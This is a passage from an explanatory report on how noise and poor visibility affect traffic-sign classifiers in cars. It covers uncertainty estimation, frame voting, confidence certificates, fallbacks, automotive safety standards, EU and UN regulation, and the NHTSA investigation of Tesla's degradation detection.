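If a group for rain at night contains 1,000 test images and 80 errors, the wrapper reports about 11% uncertainty rather than the observed error rate of 8%, because it uses an upper bound that should hold with 99.9% confidence. The bound is more cautious for small groups, so a group of 200 images with no errors still gets 3.4% uncertainty.

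A tree divides conditions at fixed values, so a tiny change in measured rain can make the uncertainty jump, which is the hard-boundary problem in the 2022 study's title. The basic wrapper also ignores softmax confidence, so it gives the same uncertainty to a "stop" at 99% and a "stop" at 65% if the conditions match.

#### A test on sign sequences

Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of frames. They used the 1,307 image sequences in the GTSRB training set and added nine simulated defects, none of them Gaussian noise: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They took the combinations of defects for calibration and testing from realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations.

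When the classifier judged each image separately, it misread 7.89% of the images in sequences of ten. Taking the most common label so far, with ties going to the most recent one, cut the average error to 5.57%. The error fell to 3.69% by the tenth image, partly because the sign got larger in the picture.

If the errors had been independent, more than half of ten frames would have been wrong in only about one sequence in 26,000. The measured error was far higher because lasting conditions caused the same mistakes repeatedly.

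The researchers then compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of the combined label. The last column is the part of the Brier score due to overconfidence, and lower is better in both columns:

| Uncertainty of the combined label | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the frames' uncertainties, as if independent | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest uncertainty of any frame | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
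| Take the highest uncertainty of any frame | 0.0588 | Almost 0 |
| Wrapper extended to sequences | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties of ten frames, each 8%, gives a claimed error rate of about one in 90 billion. Multiplication has a better Brier score than taking the highest uncertainty, but it is the most dangerous method in the table, so the Brier score alone is a poor basis for choosing a method.

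The extended wrapper adds facts about the sequence of frames to the decision tree's inputs. It needed only two of them for its best result, the share of frames that agree with the combined label and the total certainty of those frames. The wrapper put 65.9% of cases in its best group, and the error rate in that group was at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

That guarantee is probably weaker than it looks. The calibration images came from only 392 original sequences, each altered in 28 ways, so many of them show the same sign. The bound also covers only conditions like those in the simulation. A developer who expects sensor noise would have to add it as a tenth defect and give the wrapper a way to measure it.

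### Locking a label on a car's own hardware

As of October 2026, there was little evidence on how such methods perform in a moving car, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested one on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that a car could carry. The system, Edge-TSR, finds signs in every third frame, tracks each sign, and classifies the cropped image. It keeps the last five readings of each sign and locks a label once that label has appeared at least three times with a high enough average confidence. Another label can replace it only by appearing at least three times with clearly higher average confidence.

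On night-time video of busy Indian streets, voting and locking together raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%. Voting without locking reached only 65.17%. Locking on confidence without counting votes reached 62.64%, and often locked a wrong label after a single confident mistake. With both, a tracked sign's label changed between consecutive observations 0.69% of the time, compared with 2.23% without locking.

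Locking stops the system from losing a sign it has already read well when confidence briefly falls, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the system locks the wrong speed limit from a distance, noise may keep confidence in the right one too low to replace it, so a stable label isn't evidence of a correct reading. Adding Edge-TSR's tracking, locking and filtering to another recogniser, YOLO-TS, improved its precision but lowered its accuracy from 72.9% to 67.0%.

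Mishra and colleagues also found that three existing systems scored 20 to 30 points lower on a standard detection measure when tested on video than on still images taken from it. The still-image set leaves out frames with severe glare or blur, so the video was a harder and more realistic test.

The system ran for 55 minutes on a 26 km drive and processed about 16 frames per second, around half its laboratory speed. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car moved about 4 metres between detections, so three readings take at least 8 metres of road and five take 16. A sign visible for two or three seconds allows enough time for five readings, but signs at junctions and motorway exits may disappear sooner. Unfamiliar signs were a bigger problem: accuracy was 37% on a video with unusual designs and signs outside the system's 41 classes. The main fault was that the system gave wrong labels with high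 confidence, which no confidence threshold would catch.

### Testing a reading with small changes

A car can also alter the image slightly, classify it again, and check whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026) found in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that this check usually adds nothing beyond the classifier's softmax confidence. They applied six mild changes: a 2-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. They combined the share of changes that left the label the same with the average change in confidence, and tested whether this score separated right answers from wrong ones. Their images were of everyday objects, scenes and eye scans, not traffic signs.

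On clean images, the score did worse than plain softmax confidence in every family of networks. For convolutional networks with only their last layer retrained, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. The test also took 8 to 15 times as long.

A small change mostly flips labels that already had a small margin, and softmax confidence reflects the margin, so the check could add information only if wrong answers moved further than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515.

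On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of noise, however, the score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. The networks were overconfident on these images by 38 percentage points on average, so their margins were misleading. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

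This benefit didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar conditions. A model that combined the score with confidence gained 0.13 on noisy images when it was fitted on labelled images with the same noise, 0.067 when it was fitted on other kinds of noise, and only 0.002 when it was fitted without noise. A carmaker can include several kinds of sensor noise when fitting such a model, so 0.067 is perhaps the most relevant figure for a car. But adding the score made the model worse on blurred images when the fitting data didn't include blur.

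Averaging the probabilities over altered copies worked better than checking whether the labels agreed. It reached 0.939 on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence. The altered copies included mirror images, which a sign classifier would have to leave out because mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign.

#### The no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh also give a rule for identifying, from the original image alone, readings that small changes are unlikely to flip. Suppose a change moves the logits by a distance L, the square root of the summed squared changes. The margin shrinks most if the top logit falls and its rival rises by L/√2 each. This shrinks the margin by √2 × L, so a label with a larger margin can't flip.

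In the opening example, noise moved the stop logit from 9.0 to 6.8 and the no-entry logit from 4.4 to 6.2. If the other logits stayed the same, the logit vector moved a distance of √(2.2² + 1.8²), or 2.84, and multiplying by √2 gives 4.02. This is less than the margin of 4.6, so a shift of this size could not change the label, even though the confidence fell to 65%.

The car can't measure L on the road without making the changes, so the developer applies all six to a set of calibration images beforehand and records the largest value of √2 × L for each image. With 999 images and a 5% risk level, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values, as in conformal prediction. The system certifies a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and its predicted class flips under any of the six changes is at most 5%. The calibration images don't need labels,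 and the system can check a new image without extra runs of the network.

The certificate held in all 84 test runs, but it covered few images. At the 5% level, it certified 23% of images overall and only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. Certified readings were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for uncertified ones, so the certificate also works as a strict filter. On corrupted images, the threshold derived from clean images certified less than 1%. A car could therefore use the certificate to confirm some easy readings, but a missing certificate is hardly a reason to brake. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right or that the confidence will stay high.

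### Measuring the noise directly

A camera can supply evidence about noise independent of the classifier. Its software has access to the exposure time and gain, and the sensor noise model in EMVA's standard predicts the noise from gain and brightness. Many sensors also have pixels shielded from light, whose fluctuations show the read-out noise directly. Without access to the sensor, software has to estimate σ from the finished picture, as Ditzel and colleagues' sign classifier does.

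Such estimates can be too high or too low. Fine texture on a sign can be mistaken for noise, which raises the estimate. A camera's own denoising lowers it by hiding noise, but leaves errors that spread over neighbouring pixels. Measurements from pixels shielded from light avoid both problems but don't capture photon noise, dirt or glare.

A noise estimate is most useful for choosing what to do next. Besides selecting a temperature, the software could use it to give an uncertainty wrapper another quality factor, or to run the blur check only on noisy images. The last option would limit the check to conditions where Kalita and Singh found that it helped rather than harmed, but it still needs testing on signs.

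### Voting among different networks

Members of a deep ensemble usually share one design. Gao and colleagues instead combined three designs, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, hoping they would make different mistakes. They used half of the GTSRB test images to measure each network's risk, counting a severe mix-up ten times as heavily as a minor one. They then added up the three sets of probabilities, giving more weight to networks with lower risk.

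On the other half of the images, the weighted vote made 11 severe errors, while EfficientNetB0 alone and a simple majority vote each made 17. But the counts are small, and when the researchers split the images again, the gap shrank to 14 against 16. The accuracy gain was also slight, from 98.13% to 98.40% in the original split.

The researchers tested the vote on worst-case changes but not on Gaussian noise. Under a strong attack, the weighted vote's accuracy fell to 62%, so the three networks often failed together. Random noise is a milder test, but Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest it carries the same risk, since noise tripled the errors that their additional classifiers missed.

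A vote among three networks also gives the car a warning when all three disagree. In this study, the voting system used AlexNet's answer in that case, although AlexNet was the least accurate of the three. A car could instead wait for another frame. All three networks receive the same image, however, so a vote can't recover a sign hidden by dirt or glare.

### Maps, slowing down and handover

When the image is poor, the car needs another source of information or a safer way to drive. Henne and colleagues describe a common design in which a separate monitor checks the AI component for faults. If the monitor detects one, it isolates the component and switches to a simpler, verified fallback.

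A digital map is a useful second source because sensor noise can't affect it. Suppose the classifier gives 65% to "stop" and 35% to "no entry", and the map shows a stop sign at that junction. If the map would show a stop sign for 95% of stop signs and 1% of no-entry signs, this evidence multiplies the odds of "stop" by 95 and raises its probability to 99.4%. The calculation assumes that the 65% is calibrated and that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the map's. Maps are least reliable for temporary signs and recent changes. If the map shows an 80 km/h limit but the classifier reads 50 with low confidence, there may be new roadworks, and the lower limit is the safer choice until the car gets a better view.

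Slowing down gives the car time to get that view. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used, slowing from 48 to 30 km/h on a dry road halves the stopping distance, from about 26 metres to 13. The car can then wait until it is half as far from the sign before deciding whether to stop. At half the distance, the sign covers four times as many pixels. If the software averages these pixels to fit the network's input, independent noise falls by half. In the running example, reducing σ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the typical probability of "stop" from 93% to 98%.

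The car should slow down gradually, since hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. It also shouldn't slow for every doubtful reading. Most of the readings that the 90% rule rejects in the running example are correct, so slowing for all of them would be a nuisance and sometimes a hazard. Combining frames before slowing would remove many of these false alarms.

Handing control to the driver takes too long to help with a single sign. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres and may pass the sign before the driver is ready. Handover suits lasting problems, such as a failing sensor or a dirty lens. The car could detect these from confidence that stays low over many signs, using a statistical test such as the one in *KS(conf)*. It would still need a way to slow or stop safely by itself if the driver didn't respond, or if the law let it drive without a driver.

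## How do safety standards and regulators treat such failures?

If a classifier's confidence falls when no part is broken, safety standards treat this as a design weakness that the developer has to find, reduce and justify. The main standards leave the developer to choose how much noise a sign classifier must withstand and how many signs it may miss. European and UN rules mostly apply to whole vehicles, not to classifiers. The most relevant US investigation is about whether a car detects poor camera visibility.

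### Broken parts and weak performance

Carmakers divide these hazards between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a short circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that remain when every part works as built but the design isn't good enough.

The same noise can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. Suppose noise with σ = 0.05 in a camera's picture of a stop sign lowers the classifier's confidence from 99% to 65%. If a failing amplifier caused the noise, ISO 26262 applies, and the remedy might be a self-test that detects the failure. If a working camera raised its gain on a dark road, ISO 21448 applies, because nothing has broken and the network is working as trained. A self-test would find no fault, so the remedy is a better classifier, a better camera, or a limit on where and when the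 car may drive itself.

ISO 21448 also separates insufficient specification from insufficient performance. The specification is insufficient if it covers only daylight but owners drive at night. If it covers noise up to σ = 0.05 and the classifier misses signs at 0.03, the classifier's performance is insufficient. A classifier can pass every test derived from an inadequate specification, so developers also have to look for conditions they didn't think of. For example, BSI, the British standards body, says tests should cover enough of the intended environment to reveal unknown conditions that trigger a weakness.

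ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats. An attacker's worst-case change to an image therefore falls under a different process, even if it acts through the same steep gradient as random noise.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both faults and weak performance in AI components. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficient performance. A developer would address corrupted network weights and low confidence on noisy images in the same safety argument.

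### What developers have to show

ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles rather than pass/fail thresholds. ISO says AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the product or the development process. Instead, the developer writes an assurance argument for each project, which is essentially a safety case for the AI components.

Three other documents address parts of that argument. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers a complete automated driving system from design to use on the road. UL 4600, an American standard, is a guide to building and judging a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes it as non-prescriptive, with both self-assessment and independent assessment. AMLAS, a University of York method, deals only with the machine-learning component.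 *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, and *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) applies the method to an object detector for self-driving cars.

| Document | Edition | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Driving automation from level 1 to level 5, and emergency systems |
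| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Automated driving at levels 3 and 4 |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision |
| AMLAS | Version 1, February 2021 | Machine-learning components in any industry |

ISO has marked all three of its documents for revision, including ISO 21448 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, but the current editions remain in force until new ones replace them.

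The scopes of ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 leave a gap at level 2, where the car steers and brakes but the driver must supervise it constantly. ISO/TS 5083 starts at level 3, where drivers may look away until the car signals them to take over. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL 4600 does not cover the driver's vigilance. Many cars on the road that read signs are at level 2 or below, so their makers have to rely mainly on ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. For fully automated cars, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 into one safety case.

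#### From the road to the data

AMLAS shows in the most detail what this means for a classifier. The developer first describes where the system will operate and which hazards the component could contribute to, then turns these into requirements on the network. These requirements must always cover both performance and robustness. A single accuracy figure isn't enough because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70.

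The next requirements concern the data and fall under four headings. Relevance means that the images resemble what the car's own camera will record. Completeness means that they cover the conditions in the operating domain, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting. Accuracy means that the labels are correct, and balance concerns the number of images of each class and condition. By these criteria, GTSRB would be a weak basis for a car that drives at night, because it contains only daytime images.

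The developer also keeps a set of verification images away from the people who build the network, since they could otherwise tune it to those images. Every requirement needs at least one test or proof, and the results have to cover combinations of conditions as well as single ones. Covering combinations is demanding, because five levels each of noise, blur, brightness and distance produce 625 of them.

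#### Monitoring and updates

Under AMLAS, the system must check during operation that the developer's assumptions still hold. If the developer assumed daylight, for example, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The system must also monitor the network's outputs and internal states for signs of error. It must stay acceptably safe when the network makes the errors the developer predicted.

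Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that can't reach its required 80% accuracy on every frame and compensates by taking the majority result over several frames. As with traffic signs, this does little against lasting dirt or glare.

Developers repeat the deployment stage each time they update the component. ISO/PAS 8800 likewise includes field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. A new version of a sign classifier can have higher overall accuracy but lower confidence on stop signs, so developers can't assume that old test results still apply.

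### One branch of a safety case for stop signs

This invented example shows how the pieces fit together for a car that has to stop by itself:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car enters a junction without stopping because it missed a stop sign or rejected a correct reading |
| Operating domain | Roads with limits up to 50 km/h, dry or wet, day or night, without snow or thick fog |
| Requirement | The car accepts "stop" at least 60 m before the sign, at any σ up to 0.05, and misses at most 1 sign in 1,000 |
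| Test evidence | Noise tests on sign images, and 3,000 approaches to different stop signs without a miss |
| Monitor | A noise estimate from the camera's gain and shielded pixels, checks for blur and glare, and an uncertainty wrapper |
| Fallback | Slow to 30 km/h, consult the map, and stop if a stop sign is still plausible |
| Remaining doubt | Untested combinations of conditions, and faults that affect both the classifier and the monitor |

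The 60-metre distance comes from the stopping formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. At 50 km/h on a wet road, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.25, the car needs 54 metres to stop, so 60 metres leaves a small margin. At that distance, a sign 75 cm wide is only about 21 pixels across if the camera has 30 pixels per degree. The noise tests should therefore use signs of that size. Testers should add the noise before the software enlarges the crop to 32 × 32, because enlarging spreads each error over neighbouring pixels.

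The requirement says "accepts" because one that covered only the label would pass a classifier whose correct readings the car throws away.

The developer would need at least 3,000 approaches without a miss to support the limit of 1 in 1,000, by the 3/n rule for sampling bounds. After one miss, the developer would need about 4,700 in total, all to different signs. GTSRB's test set has about ten physical signs per class on average, and ten signs without a miss give an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate.

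The bound for each condition depends on how many approaches test it. If 300 of the 3,000 approaches take place on rainy nights, the bound for rainy nights is 1%, ten times the allowed rate. The developer can run more tests on rainy nights, keep the car from driving itself then, or argue that the fallback covers the difference.

The fallback has little time to spare. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 60 metres away, it reaches 30 km/h about 29 metres from the sign. It needs 23 metres to stop from that speed on a wet road, which leaves 6 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, before it must decide whether to stop. By then, the camera has captured three and a half seconds of new frames, and the sign has grown from 21 to about 56 pixels wide. If the monitor reacts a second late, at 46 metres, the car has to begin stopping before it has slowed to 30 km/h.

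A second branch has to limit needless stops, because a stationary car isn't automatically safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so nothing public links these stops to a perception error.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) address the remaining doubt with templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail despite its evidence. One defeater here is that the monitor and the classifier use the same camera, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Another is that the map may be out of date at junctions where workers have just put up a new sign. The developer answers each defeater with evidence or records it as a risk that someone has to accept.

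#### What the Gaussian-noise test contributes

In this case, a Gaussian-noise test supports the narrow claim that random sensor noise up to σ = 0.05 rarely makes the car miss a stop sign it would otherwise accept. The test can also help set the monitor's threshold. If the miss rate starts to climb at σ = 0.04, the car should begin to slow at that level rather than at 0.05. The test also makes updates easy to check, because developers can run the old and new classifiers on identical noisy images and look for signs whose confidence has fallen.

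Even the narrow claim requires evidence that the test applies to the camera. The developer has to measure the camera's noise at its highest gain, show that σ stays below 0.05, and repeat part of the test with noise that has passed through the camera's own processing. A simulator may not be enough. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, and they recommend testing such properties on real hardware.

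The noise test doesn't cover glare, dirt, fog, or a parked van that hides the sign. It starts from a cropped image, so it also leaves out the software that finds the sign in the frame. And it doesn't show whether the car brakes in time once it has accepted the sign.

Proofs have the same limitation. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a guarantee for pixel changes of less than 0.06 around one image is little help in predicting how the network will perform in rain. They prefer changes that correspond to something that happens on the road, such as blur from material on the lens. Gaussian noise can meet that criterion if the developer ties σ to light level and gain, but not if the developer simply takes σ from a benchmark.

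### The law in Europe and under the UN agreement

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. BSI mentions that UN vehicle-approval rules might cite ISO 21448, which would make compliance part of getting a car approved.

The EU law closest to sign reading is Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system alerts a driver who exceeds the speed limit, which it may get from a camera that reads signs, from map data, or from both. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 sets the tests, including a drive on real roads in which the system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance.

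That pass mark is based on distance driven rather than the number of signs read correctly. On a 400 km drive, the system could be wrong for 40 km and still pass. One misread sign at the start of a 10 km stretch counts as much as twenty misread signs that each apply for 500 metres. Accurate map data can also make up for a weak camera. The test therefore reveals little about how noise affects a classifier, and it doesn't cover stop signs. The driver stays in control and can override the system, which is one reason a 10% error rate can be tolerable here but would not be in a car that brakes by itself.

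The EU AI Act is more general. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but sets no numerical limit. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act doesn't cover products regulated by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. The robustness requirement would therefore apply to carmakers through future vehicle rules, in whatever form the Commission gives it.

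UN regulations come closer to addressing poor images. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system, requires manufacturers to have strategies for detecting and compensating for conditions that shorten the range of the car's sensors. The car might slow down, hand control back to the driver, or prevent the system from being switched on, for example. The manufacturer describes these strategies and the approval authority assesses them. UN Regulation No. 171 covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems generally, based on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and sent it for a vote in June.

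### The US investigation of Tesla's cameras

The US does not require comparable approval before cars are sold. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate defects afterwards. In October 2024 it opened an evaluation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a level 2 system, after four crashes in reduced visibility. The agency was assessing whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

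On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which draws on Reuters, says the agency had reports of nine incidents that could be linked to the problem, one of them fatal, and was looking into six more. It traces the system under investigation to Tesla's switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

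That system is a run-time monitor that Tesla calls degradation detection. NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether it can detect when visibility has become poor and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". The agency is treating a failure to detect bad images as a possible defect, separate from any error FSD makes in recognizing objects.

The monitor has to respond while the images are still getting worse, because the driver needs time to take over. At 110 km/h, a car travels 153 metres in the 5 seconds a driver might need. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a warning issued only after confidence collapses will often come too late.

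Electrek wrote in March that NHTSA had found that the system fails to warn drivers, but the agency's own wording is more cautious. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure" to detect the problem and alert the driver. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, adds that the letter contains 24 requests and set a deadline of 12 August. The requests include one for material on an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", and they also cover a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

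As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the agency had closed the case or that Tesla had recalled the cars over it. An engineering analysis can end with or without a recall. The reported conditions are glare, fog and airborne dust, not sensor noise, so a Gaussian-noise test would probably not have revealed the problem. The case is still relevant to noise because a monitor that misses glare that whites out the image is unlikely to detect subtler damage reliably.

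### Should a fixed noise test be compulsory?

Berghoff and colleagues called in 2021 for compulsory test criteria. One reason to fix the noise test is that developers who choose their own noise range can choose one that their classifier passes, and outsiders often can't check. Popa notes that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed, as are the reasons for the two stops in live lanes. A public test with a published σ would let regulators and buyers compare cars. It would also be inexpensive to run, and anyone with access to the classifier could repeat it. The law already sets a numerical pass mark for reading the road in its speed-assistance rules.

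The opposing case comes mainly from the people who write standards, who argue against detailed rules in general rather than noise tests in particular. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible while uses vary so much and the technology keeps changing. UL Standards & Engagement quotes Philip Koopman, who led the development of UL 4600, as saying that a safety case helps ensure safety "without overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology". This approach sets goals and lets developers choose how to meet them. UL Standards & Engagement gives the example of avoiding pedestrians, which a car can do by steering around them, or by stopping if it can't.

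A rule that set a noise test would also have to specify the image size, resizing and compression as well as σ. A more serious objection is that developers would train for the test. Training on strong noise made Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network much less accurate in fog, so a strict noise test on its own could make cars perform worse in weather that causes crashes.

These objections apply mainly to a single pass mark for noise, and much less to compulsory reporting. A regulator could require every maker to test its cars on a fixed set of signs, at several noise levels and in fog, glare and low contrast, and to publish the share of signs the car accepts, the share it misreads and the calibration error. Training for noise at the expense of fog would then be visible in the results. Makers would still need a safety case, because no fixed set of images covers every road, but outsiders would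 have some figures to check it against.
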